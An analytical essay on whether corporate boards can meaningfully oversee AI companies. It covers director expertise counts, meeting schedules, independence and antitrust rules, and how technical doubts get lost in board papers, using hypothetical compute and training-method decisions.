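# Can corporate boards oversee AI businesses? Technical knowledge, incentives and power in the boardroom

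## What a board does and what overseeing AI requires

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss a company's chief executive, and approves the company's major decisions. Directors do not run the business from day to day, and most have other jobs or are retired. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* allows managers to run a company "under the direction of" the board, as happens in any large company. Some other countries, including Germany, split the work between one body that manages and another that supervises.

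Boards of businesses that depend on AI face decisions that are both very large and very technical. Whether part-time directors can judge these decisions depends on who the directors are, how they work and what judging a decision involves.

### Who sits on a board

The fullest figures cover the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits directors, counted 10.7 directors on the average board. About nine of them were independent, meaning that they were not company executives and had no material tie to the company. On 65% of boards, only one director was not independent, usually the chief executive. Almost a third of the independent directors were current or former chief executives, and another 28% came from finance. New directors have similar backgrounds. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), 37% were current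 or former chief executives, and the average age was 60. Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found that most boards across a wider range of American companies also have eight to 12 directors.

Shareholders elect directors, but they rarely get to choose between candidates. The board, usually through a nominating committee, proposes one person for each seat, and shareholders vote on the nominees. At 89% of S&P 500 companies, every director stands for election each year, according to Spencer Stuart. Most companies require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but the board can generally refuse the offer. Under Delaware law, the holders of a majority of shares can also remove directors before their terms end, with some exceptions. Turnover was only 7% in 2025, and in an average year since 2014 about a third of boards appointed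 no new directors.

Some AI developers depart from this pattern. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stockholders elect some directors and a trust elects the rest. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the directors they chose now form a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists its president, Daniela Amodei, as the board's chair.

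### Meetings and committees

The average S&P 500 board met 7.1 times in 2025, or about once every seven weeks, down from 8.1 times in 2015. About a third of boards met five times or fewer, though one met 28 times. The average independent director sits on two public company boards and so has to divide their time between them. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) describes directors as part-timers who rely heavily on the information management presents to them.

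Much of a board's detailed work happens in committees, small groups of directors who each cover one area. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for executives' pay and a nominating committee for finding directors. Audit committees meet most often, about eight times a year. Companies can mostly choose which other committees to have. Spencer Stuart found that 18% of companies had a separate science and technology committee in 2025, up from 12% in 2020. The share was 45% in health care, 20% in information technology and zero in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta. On boards without such a committee, the audit committee or the full board may oversee technology instead.

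A committee can use nearly all of the board's powers if the board grants them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes corporate governance principles, nonetheless holds the full board responsible for the committee's decisions. Boards decide by majority vote, normally with one vote per director, so the other members can outvote a lone specialist.

### Approving a strategy and running a company

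The usual account of how a board's job differs from an executive's comes from *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), which divides a business decision into four steps: initiation (proposing it), ratification (choosing whether to go ahead), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (measuring how it went and setting rewards accordingly). Executives initiate and implement decisions, and the board ratifies and monitors them.

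To build a new data centre, for example, the executives find a site, negotiate a contract and bring the board a forecast of costs and revenue. The board approves the plan, rejects it or postpones the decision. If it approves, the executives build the data centre, and the board later compares the results with the forecast. If the results are bad enough, the board can look for a new chief executive.

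The split exists because shareholders bear most of the loss when a decision by a large company's executives goes wrong. Fama and Jensen argued that this makes executives more likely to stray from shareholders' interests unless somebody else controls the decision. A board that started designing the data centre itself would later have to judge its own work. In practice, the split is not always clear. At 39% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive also chairs the board.

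Fama and Jensen also explained why this arrangement is hard to work. Large organisations depend on "specific information", their term for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. It makes sense for the people who have this knowledge to make the proposals. But directors must then ratify and monitor decisions that rest on knowledge they lack, and the people who have it are the ones whose work the directors are checking.

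Delaware law largely leaves directors to decide how hard to press management. They may rely on subordinates, but the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* says they should review information from management "critically and not accept it blindly". They must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them. Under the business judgment rule, courts avoid second-guessing a decision that careful and disinterested directors reached in good faith.

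### Developers, users and two technical bets

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI do little else, while Alphabet and Meta also run older businesses. An AI user is a company that uses models others have trained, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal article about users only, treats the choice of whether to adopt AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. The hard questions it raises are whether rivals will pull ahead and what the company owes to staff whose work the software takes over.

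A company that uses AI can usually try a model on its own work before spending much, and can often change supplier afterwards, whereas a developer has to commit money before the model exists. Evidence about the boards of AI users therefore applies only partly to the boards of developers, mostly where it concerns how directors get information and respond to it.

The most important decisions in overseeing AI are technical bets, meaning large, hard-to-reverse decisions whose outcome depends on how a technology develops or behaves. AI developers repeatedly make two kinds.

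One is a commitment to computing capacity, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took that figure from the company's share-sale filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. On Mowshowitz's figures, that is about six times the company's cash and about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The argument for signing is that revenue had just grown by 45% in three months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company would still have to pay if its customers left, which they can do at any time.

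A director who approves contracts on this scale also approves a forecast about research, whether or not the board papers present it that way. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's plan as a bet on one line of research, AI that improves itself, with the company claiming that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. If that research stalls, the company would not lose all the money, because the chips could still serve customers or run other experiments.

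The other kind of bet is the release of a model whose dangers the company has only partly measured. Before a release, a developer's staff test whether the model will, for example, help someone break into computer networks. These tests can show that a danger exists, but they cannot rule one out, because testers with other methods or more time might find what these testers missed. Anthropic has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download. It can withdraw one that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

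### A test of meaningful oversight

A board oversees a technical bet meaningfully if it learns of the bet in time, understands it well enough to question it, has reason to question it, and can change or stop it. To question the bet, directors need to know which assumption it rests on and notice when an answer about that assumption is weak, which takes less expertise than doing the research.

Each part of the test has a counterpart in the OECD principles, which call for directors to get timely and accurate information, act on a fully informed basis, exercise independent judgement, and replace key executives when necessary. The principles present these as separate good practices. The test makes the stronger claim that a board needs all of them at once, and an invented case shows why.

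Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer wants to sign a ten-year, $40 billion contract for data centres full of one kind of chip. The chip suits one method of training models. Two of the company's senior researchers think the method will stop improving within three years.

Suppose the directors are competent, sceptical and free to refuse, but first hear of the contract in May. The chief executive had already signed a preliminary agreement in March, with a $5 billion penalty for withdrawal. Refusing now would cost $5 billion and leave the company short of chips next year, so they approve.

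If the directors received the papers in February but did not understand the training method, they would ask sensible questions about interest rates, the landlord's credit and the construction timetable, but none would address the assumption on which the $40 billion depends.

The directors could also have the understanding, but the board could be made up of old friends of the chief executive and investors who plan to sell their shares within the year, at a price that the announcement will raise. Everyone at the table would know about the two researchers, but nobody would bring them up.

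In the last case, the directors are well informed, competent and willing to act, but the chief executive controls the votes that elect them. If they reject the contract, the chief executive can replace them within days.

The contract goes through in every case, and strength in the other conditions never makes up for the missing one. Real cases are less clear-cut because a condition can be partly met. A board that learns of the contract late may still get it cut in half, and directors who lack the votes to stop it can resign publicly, which some chief executives would rather avoid.

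### Why AI strains the test

Boards were approving risky technology, from jet engines to new drugs, long before AI. AI is harder to oversee because it combines difficulties that other industries mostly face one or two at a time.

Speed is the most obvious difficulty in overseeing an AI business. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', while noting claims that demand is lower in summer anyway. A board on the average S&P 500 schedule would have met about twice in that quarter. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that directors' legal duties change more slowly than the technology, but argues that they are broad enough to apply to new situations. That seems right, and it suggests that infrequent meetings are a bigger problem than the law. They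 are also among the easier problems to fix, since boards can schedule more meetings, and one S&P 500 audit committee met 36 times in a year.

Results are harder to check at an AI developer than at a drug or mining company. A drug company's directors can rely on clinical trials that a regulator reviews before the drug goes on sale, and a mining company can send its rock samples to a second laboratory. An AI developer's most important results often come from internal experiments on unreleased models, and repeating one may take more computing power than any outside checker has. The OECD recommends that directors of companies that rely on complex risk models learn where those models may fail, and at an AI developer the same advice would apply to the product itself.

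Jørgensen and Heide think AI may narrow the gap between boards and executives, because it gives directors analytical help that only management used to have. It may well help a director find the weak point in a 300-page board pack, but it is less useful for finding what management left out. Their article cites a July 2026 Deloitte survey in which nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled AI for board work.

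Boards also have to decide which experts to consult about AI. A board that doubts the accounts can hire an accountant, and a second accountant will probably agree with the first, but specialists in AI disagree about basic matters, including how dangerous the technology is. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports critics' view that AI start-ups are moving much faster than research on alignment, the work of making AI systems' values match human ones. It also allows that the gravest of these fears may sound far-fetched. A director who consults two experts may get two answers and have no way to rank them. Fama and Jensen's account assumed that the relevant knowledge existed somewhere in the organisation and was merely hard to pass along. On an open research question, that knowledge may not exist anywhere yet, and the board's choice of adviser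 comes close to determining the answer it gets.

Finally, some of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company. If a compute contract goes wrong, shareholders lose money, so directors who answer to them have strong reason to examine it beforehand. If a released model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer may lose little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the typical board as overseeing a company with the goal of maximising value for shareholders. Such a board has less reason to ask about harm that wouldn't cause the company losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal structures to give their directors wider concerns. The chapter doubts that this will be enough, because employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's profits can push its board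 towards profit too.

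## How few directors know AI, and why

Somewhere between 3% and 17% of directors at the largest American companies have expertise in AI, depending on who counts and how. In 2025, 83% of the S&P 500 told investors that AI was a risk to their business, up from 12% two years earlier, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. But few of these companies have recruited directors who could judge that risk. The reasons include antitrust law and a long-standing preference for former chief executives.

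### Counting AI-expert directors

A listed American company publishes a proxy statement before its annual meeting, with a short biography of each board candidate. Most large companies add a skills matrix, a grid showing each director's skills. Counts of directors with AI expertise rely on disclosures like these, so they measure what companies write about their directors.

EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026), The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice* (April 2026) and Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) all cover the S&P 500. The Morgan Stanley report uses data from ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. ISS's own *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 American companies, most of them smaller than those in the S&P 500. ISS-Corporate, an affiliate of ISS, made an earlier count of the S&P 500.

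| Source | Companies and date | Test for a director | Companies with at least one | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2024 | Company discloses AI expertise | 20% | – |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, December 2025 | Company discloses AI expertise | – | 2.7% |
| ISS | 3,048 companies, January 2026 | Company discloses "specialized AI skills" | 16% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | Experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic | 68% | 17% (excluding executives) |
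| EY | S&P 500, July 2026 | Company cites AI experience | 37% | 5% |

Timing might explain why EY's share of directors is higher than The Conference Board's, since most companies published new proxy statements between the two dates. It can't explain Morgan Stanley's figures, which are from a month before EY's. ISS defines AI skill loosely, and it is generous with other skills too. It credits 75% of non-executive directors with technology skills and 48% with information security skills, where The Conference Board found 51% and 27%. The ISS share is less than double The Conference Board's for both of those skills, but six times as high for AI.

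Counts of expert directors probably diverge most for AI because there is no agreed definition of an AI expert. American securities rules define a "financial expert" and require companies to say whether their audit committee has one. But with AI, each company decides whether to mention it in a director's biography, and each data firm decides whether the mention is enough to count the director as an expert.

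Even the two ISS counts are hard to reconcile. In January 2026, ISS found only 128 companies with two or more AI-skilled directors in the five sectors where such directors are most common. In its June data, 24% of S&P 500 boards had three or more, which is about 120 companies in that index alone. A stricter test in January seems a likelier explanation than a surge in appointments between the two counts.

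EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covers the filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Of these, 35% mentioned AI in at least one director's biography, up from 23% a year earlier. The experience behind these mentions ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to a biography did so for a director who was already on the board.

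By EY's count, the share of S&P 500 companies with an AI-expert director rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, but that growth is less impressive than it looks. Some of those directors will have learned something about AI since 2022, though others may only have had their biographies reworded. Companies also have more places to mention AI. The share with a skills matrix rose from 38% in 2020 to 80% in 2025, according to the *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

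In the ISS data, 69% of directors listed as having AI skills have been chief executives and 13% have been chief technology officers, compared with 62% and 5% of all non-executive directors. People with technical careers are over-represented in this group, but its typical member has been a chief executive and has never been a chief technology officer.

Counts based on skills matrices can also miss directors who know AI. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports that Meta, which develops its own AI models, published no information about its directors' skills in 2025. Such a count would therefore include no AI experts from Meta, even if some of its directors had that expertise.

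### How experts spread over boards

Even if few directors are AI experts, a fair number of boards can have one. If 5% of directors qualify, as EY found, and they are spread across boards at random, about 43% of 11-member boards would have at least one expert (1 − 0.95^11). About 33% would have exactly one, 9% would have two, and 1.5% would have three or more. At The Conference Board's figure of 2.7%, about 26% of boards would have at least one.

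EY's actual figure of 37% is a little below the 43% that chance would produce, so the experts are slightly concentrated. The ISS data show more clustering. If the 17% of directors with AI skills sat on boards at random, fewer than 20% of boards would have none, but 32% have none. About a third of companies in information technology and in real estate have three or more such directors, while no energy company does.

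Having three experts rather than one matters because the other directors can't easily check a lone expert. Specialists disagree about AI, so a board with only one may mistake that person's opinion for the state of the field. If that person misses a meeting or leaves, the board loses all its AI expertise, which ISS calls a "key-person risk". Three experts on a board of 11 would still be a minority, but they could argue with each other in front of the other directors.

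### Self-ratings and committee charters

The most widely repeated figure on this subject is that 66% of boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* credits it to the consultancy McKinsey, whose *The AI reckoning* quotes it, but the figure comes from a survey in Deloitte's *Governance of AI*.

Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, 84% of them directors and the rest executives. More than half came from organisations with annual revenue below $1 billion, and only 42% served at listed companies, so the result is weak evidence about the S&P 500 in particular. The change since mid-2024, when 79% gave the same answer, may be more informative than the 2025 figure itself.

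The Conference Board got more favorable answers from 130 executives, most of them at American public companies. Of these, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low or no fluency. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since "limited knowledge" and "moderate fluency" could describe the same board. Directors and executives who know little about AI are also poorly placed to judge a board's fluency, because they don't know how much there is to know.

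A different measure, disclosed oversight, is whether a company has told investors which directors are responsible for AI. These can be the full board or a committee whose charter, the document that sets out its duties, mentions AI. ISS found such disclosure at only 8% of its 3,048 companies. Wenger, an analyst at the voting adviser Glass Lewis, found it at 54% of the S&P 100 in 2025. Of the companies that disclosed oversight, 63% had given the job to a committee and 37% to the full board. EY's Fortune 100 review found that 40% had made at least one committee responsible, up from 11% a year earlier. This was usually the audit committee.

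Company size probably explains most of the gap between 8% and 54%, because large companies face more questions from investors and publish more. Location matters too. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, found board oversight of AI at around seven in ten large European companies.

A company can assign oversight of AI to directors who have no expertise in it. Citigroup's technology committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI, but Wenger notes that the bank named no director with AI expertise in 2025 and relied on training for directors instead. Lockheed Martin, a weapons maker, divided oversight of AI among its full board and three committees, and did identify directors with AI expertise.

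Boards also discuss AI without putting it in a charter. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for it at full-board meetings. NACD is an association of American directors whose members may be keener than most, but the gap between 62% and the 8% that ISS found is too wide for that to be the only explanation. Low counts of disclosed oversight are therefore weak evidence that boards ignore AI. The low counts of expert directors are more worrying, because a board can discuss AI at every meeting and still not recognise a weak answer.

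### A preference for chief executives

Some causes of the shortage are better documented than others. Recruitment firms publish good figures on whom boards appoint and how often, but the claim that there are too few candidates rests mostly on what recruiters say. Independence and antitrust rules are matters of law, but their effect on recruitment is hard to measure because boards seldom announce whom they decided not to approach. The arguments about pay and outdated knowledge are plausible but rest on only indirect evidence.

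Boards mostly appoint people who have run companies or their finances. Spencer Stuart found that 64% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026 had experience as a chief executive or in finance, up from 59% in 2025. The share who were current or former chief executives had risen by 14 percentage points since 2021. Over the same five years, as companies added AI to their lists of risks, the share who had led a single function, such as technology, marketing or human resources, fell from 21% to 13%.

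Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* cites figures from another recruitment firm, Heidrick & Struggles, showing that only 6% of new directors at Fortune 500 companies in 2025 had ever been a chief technology, information or data officer. About 19% had ever worked in the technology sector, in any role.

There is a reasonable case for preferring directors who have run a large company. They have made expensive bets, lived with the results and learned how executives present bad news. Brian Campbell of The Conference Board, quoted in Sustainability HQ's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%*, suggests that boards may be placing more value on experience and continuity in uncertain times.

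The case for appointing former chief executives is weaker at a company whose largest bets are technical. Someone who ran a consumer goods company can tell when a sales forecast is too hopeful because they have seen many of them. The same person has probably never seen a forecast of how much a model will improve with ten times the computing power, and has no failed ones to compare it with. One former chief executive on a board is useful for judging sales forecasts, but a fourth adds little that the other three lack.

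### Is the pool of candidates really thin?

According to the Heidrick & Struggles report, few directors yet have deep experience of AI. Martin Rowinski, who runs another recruitment firm, Boardsi, told Axios that boards are struggling to recruit such people. Recruiters see more searches than anyone else, so their accounts deserve some weight, but they also earn their living from searches that companies find hard to do alone.

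Surveys suggest that many boards are not looking for directors who know AI. In Deloitte's survey, 40% of respondents said that AI had made them think differently about who should be on the board, but only 10% said that their board was adding AI specialists as directors. The Conference Board found that 21% of executives expected their company to add directors with expertise in AI or technology. If a board never searched for an expert, a shortage of candidates can't be the main reason it lacks one. Some boards may have searched earlier and given up, or decided that training their existing directors would be enough.

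The pool of candidates is also smaller when boards require more than AI knowledge. Corporate Board Member describes the hard-to-find candidate as someone with both AI expertise and substantial board experience. Only 24% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026 were joining a public company's board for the first time, down from 34% in 2024. A professor of machine learning, or the head of AI at a medium-sized software company, would usually lack the required board experience, however much they knew about AI. People can get board experience only if a board appoints them without it, so boards cause this part of the shortage themselves.

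Almost 700 people with AI skills, as ISS defines them, hold 900 board seats in the S&P 500, or about 1.3 each. If experts were extremely scarce, one would expect the same few people to sit on many boards. Limits on outside commitments may hold the average down, since 86% of S&P 500 boards restrict how many other public company boards their directors can join. The ISS definition is also loose, and a count of people who had built large AI systems would be much smaller. Still, the figures suggest that companies could find people with some relevant background if they wanted them.

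### Slow turnover

A board that wants an expert has to wait for a seat to open or add a new one. Spencer Stuart counted 364 new independent directors at 488 S&P 500 companies in 2026, the fewest since 2016. Going by EY's figures, about 307 of those companies would have no AI-expert director. If one in five new directors were an expert, and each joined a board without one, it would take a little over four years for all 307 to have one, and far longer for every board to have three.

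Shareholders rarely speed this up. Castro and colleagues found that 63 nominees at American companies failed to win majority support in 2026. Only four have left their boards, and boards rejected 11 resignations.

Low turnover slows boards from adding directors who know AI, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. In 2025, 418 directors left S&P 500 boards, and only 364 appointments followed. Most companies can also easily add a seat or two. Boards filled most of their openings with people from other backgrounds.

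### Independence rules and conflicts of interest

A company's own engineers know its AI systems best, but stock exchange rules limit how many of them can be directors. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and neither exchange counts anyone who has worked for the company within the past three years as independent. Employees generally can't serve on the audit or pay committees either.

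Under these rules, a board of 11 could have six independent directors and five of the company's engineers. Most large companies have only one insider on the board, so custom keeps engineers out more than the rules do. The custom has a sound basis, because an engineer who votes against the chief executive's plan still has to work for the chief executive afterwards, and the plan may be the engineer's own project.

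Outside experts often have ties to the company's suppliers. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if he or she works for a business that received more than $1 million from the company in a year, or more than 2% of that business's own revenue, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore much higher for very large suppliers. An employee of an AI start-up with $20 million in revenue would fail the test if the company paid the start-up more than $1 million in a year. Microsoft's annual revenue is well over $250 billion, so a Microsoft employee could sit on a bank's board and pass the test even if the bank paid Microsoft $1 billion a year. The bank's board would still have to decide whether the relationship was material in other ways.

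Passing the test doesn't remove the conflict of interest. When the bank chooses between Microsoft's AI products and Google's, a director from Microsoft should leave the room. The bank would lose its AI expert for the decision that most needed one.

AI developers have a harder time finding directors who know AI, because most people who know how to build the most advanced models work for a rival or own shares in one. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a competing chatbot. Developers can appoint university researchers instead, but many of them consult for AI companies or depend on them for computing power.

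### Antitrust limits on shared directors

Companies that compete with each other also face a legal problem. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. It applies to companies above a size threshold of roughly $50 million, which regulators adjust every year. It exempts companies that compete only in a small part of their business, for example where the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total.

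Holding both positions is enough for the government to challenge a shared director, without proof that the director passed on secrets or harmed competition. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies became rivals in mobile phones and regulators were examining the overlap.

Section 8 rarely stops a company that only uses AI, such as a hospital chain, from recruiting directors from an AI developer, because the two don't usually compete. It restricts developers more, since they can't appoint each other's directors or senior officers to their boards. As developers expand into search, office software and programming tools, they compete with more companies, and the ban covers those companies too. The ban's wording doesn't cover a rival's researcher who isn't an officer, but the rival would be unlikely to let one of its researchers serve and read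 a competitor's board papers.

The limits can affect board observers, who attend meetings and receive the papers but have no vote. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, gained an observer's seat there after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that OpenAI's new board had made good progress and that the seat was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were looking into the partnership at the time, and many industry commentators assumed their scrutiny was the real reason. Later in July, Microsoft named OpenAI among its competitors in its annual report.

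In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department argued in a court filing that Section 8 can apply to observers as well as directors. If courts accept that view, a developer could not get around the ban by giving a rival's executive a non-voting seat. The ban is meant to stop competitors from coordinating prices or plans, which they could easily do through a shared director. But it also bars some of the people best able to question a developer's technical plans from sitting on its board.

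### Pay, time and outdated knowledge

The average S&P 500 director earned $336,352 in 2025, mostly in shares. For someone who spends 250 hours a year on the job, that is about $1,350 an hour, but it is small compared with what AI developers pay their most valued staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. That is an extreme case, reported by a competitor of Meta, but even much smaller packages make a director's fee a minor consideration.

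Time is probably the larger obstacle. A retired chief executive can read a 300-page board pack on a weekday, while a researcher at an AI developer would have to fit board work around a demanding job and get the employer's permission to serve. This may partly explain why 54% of the directors S&P 500 boards appointed in 2026 were retired, although boards may simply prefer retired people.

Another problem is that retired experts' knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The Heidrick & Struggles report says that long-serving directors and chief executives "very often don't have current AI expertise". In the ISS data, 62% of directors with AI skills joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so most of that group joined before ChatGPT's release that November. Morgan Stanley points out that few non-executive directors are likely to have led the adoption of AI as executives. Independent directors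 who left S&P 500 boards in 2026 had served an average of 11.3 years. A director appointed that long ago for their knowledge of AI would have joined before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Some of what such a director knows is still useful. Someone who ran a bank's fraud-detection team in 2014 learned that a model can score well on old data and fail on new cases, and that a team should not grade its own model. Those lessons help in judging a developer's test results. They help much less in judging whether a new training method will keep improving, or whether a safety test for a chatbot applies to a system that works unsupervised for days.

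Many directors keep learning about AI. In Deloitte's survey, 59% of respondents said board members were studying AI on their own, and 48% said the board received basic training. A director who took a basic course in early 2025 would already need another.

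## How technical information reaches the board

Even a director who knows AI well depends on other people to learn what is happening inside the company. Most of what directors learn about a technical bet comes from managers' papers and presentations. Everyone who passes the information on shortens it, usually for good reasons. They tend to cut assumptions and disagreements first, though the board needs these most.

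### From a research memo to a vote

A hypothetical AI developer's research team has found a cheaper way to train models and wants to use it for the company's next model, which would need $6 billion worth of chips. If the method works at that scale, the model should bring in $15 billion. If it fails, the company can get about $3 billion of value from the chips in other ways.

The team's six researchers write a 12-page memo. The method has worked in every experiment so far, but the largest one used only 1% of the computing power that the full model would need. On average, the researchers put the chance of success at 55%. One puts it at 25% because the savings shrank a little with each larger experiment. That researcher wants to run a mid-sized test first, which would cost $300 million and take four months. The team's leader puts the 55% on page one and the objection on page nine.

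The head of research cuts the memo to two pages for the chief executive and changes the 55% to "more likely than not to succeed". The head of research expects a rival to release a similar model in the spring, so the summary mentions the mid-sized test only to reject it because the delay would be too long. The summary leaves out the objection and the shrinking savings.

The chief executive agrees and asks the finance staff to write a paper for the board's technology committee. They know how to forecast revenue but can't assess the training method, so six of the paper's eight pages cover costs, revenue and financing. A table of eleven risks lists technical risk as "moderate." The paper offers the committee a choice between approving the plan now and waiting a year. It doesn't include the test as an option because the chief executive has already ruled it out.

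The committee discusses the paper for 40 minutes and recommends approval. The full board then spends 25 minutes on the plan, including 15 on the presentation. A director asks how confident the company is in the technology. The head of research truthfully answers that the method has worked at every scale the team has tried. Nobody asks what the largest scale was, and the board approves the plan unanimously.

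Nobody lied, but the directors never saw the main choice, which was whether to buy the chips now or run the mid-sized test first. At a 55% chance of success, buying now has an expected profit of $3.6 billion (0.55 × 15 + 0.45 × 3 − 6). If the test reliably showed whether the method works, testing first would have an expected profit of $4.65 billion (0.55 × 9 − 0.3), because the company would buy the chips only after a success. Testing first is therefore better unless the four-month delay would cost more than about $1 billion. Directors who know nothing about AI could usefully debate the cost of that delay, but only if they knew the test was possible. If the dissenting researcher's estimate of 25% is right, buying now would only break even on average.

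Surveys suggest that companies often have trouble at these steps. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) draws on responses collected since 2018 from 1,857 directors and governance staff. Of these, 47% thought their board papers said too little about the implications of the information, and 54% said the key messages were hard to find. Only 56% of organisations gave managers a clear, detailed brief on what the board wanted. One participant in a discussion group said that their team put papers into the pack without reviewing them, and that the executives who were supposed to check them generally had no time. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Pantelides works for Board Intelligence, which sells software for board papers, and some respondents may have taken the survey because they were already unhappy with their papers.

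The standard advice on board papers would help with some of these problems and worsen others. Pantelides recommends that authors state how confident they are and why, which would have kept the 55% in the paper. Pantelides also favours short papers without technical language, but warns that rigid page limits can exclude necessary information on complex subjects. It takes one plain sentence to report that the largest experiment used 1% of the planned computing power, but a finance author who didn't know why this mattered would probably cut it.

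### Hours and pages

Estimates of how much time directors spend on board work vary. Directors of public companies told Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spent an average of 242 hours a year on board duties. An undated Spencer Stuart survey put the figure at 321 hours, but that came from a follow-up with only 95 directors of public and private companies. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the average for independent directors rose from less than 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade. At eight hours a day, these estimates amount to about 30 to 40 days a year for meetings, committees, reading and travel.

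The average board pack, the set of papers for one meeting, was 220 pages long in 2025, up 27% since 2019. Pantelides estimates that reading one would take between seven and 20 hours, but has heard anecdotally that directors spend about four, which would leave 65 seconds per page. A director whose board meets seven times a year would need between 49 and 140 hours to read every pack properly. Sixty-three percent of respondents weren't confident that directors had fully read and digested the pack.

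American directors can receive between 300 and more than 500 pages for a group of board and committee meetings, according to a survey by the Society for Corporate Governance and Board Intelligence, covered in Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026). At half of the organisations, directors had said in the past two years that the materials were too long.

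Technical information can also reach directors late. More than half of the organisations in the American survey set the agenda at least four weeks before a meeting. In Pantelides's data, only 48% always get the papers to directors five working days ahead, and 17% rarely or never do. If an important experiment finishes after the papers have gone out, directors may first see the result on a slide in the meeting, or not until the next one. Some news never appears in the papers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that its board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

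It would help if every paper on a technical bet had to state the largest scale at which the team had tested the idea, and what the team's main sceptic would do instead. Sending directors more material would help less and wouldn't solve the problem. If the company had added the full research memo to the pack, the objection would still have been on page nine, and a typical director would have had about a minute to read that page.

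### Why a stricter board may hear less

Chief executives can also hold information back on purpose. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) is the best-known analysis of why they might. It starts from the fact that a board needs the same information to advise the chief executive and to monitor them. A chief executive who tells the board about a problem gets better advice. But the board then knows enough to interfere, and an independent board is more likely to do so.

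In a simplified version, A is what the board's advice is worth to the chief executive, L is what the chief executive loses if the board takes over the decision, and p is the chance that it does. The chief executive gains from sharing the information only if A is greater than p × L. If A is 10 and L is 25, the chief executive will share as long as p is below 40%. If a friendly board would interfere 30% of the time and a strict one 60%, the chief executive will tell only the friendly board about a problem, so only that board can step in.

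Adams and Ferreira (2007) conclude that a management-friendly board is sometimes better for shareholders. Their argument assumes that the chief executive has information the board can't easily get elsewhere, values the board's advice and dislikes losing control. Ferreira and Li (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that the 2007 model also has no pay contracts and no way to replace the chief executive. Real boards can use pay contracts and replace the chief executive, so they have other ways to encourage openness.

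The assumption about private information fits AI developers very well, because their key results come from unpublished experiments. The assumption about advice fits less well. If few directors know AI, their advice on a training method is worth little to the chief executive, who may then tell even a friendly board very little. Boards therefore have another reason to recruit experts, because a chief executive has more to gain from talking to directors who can help.

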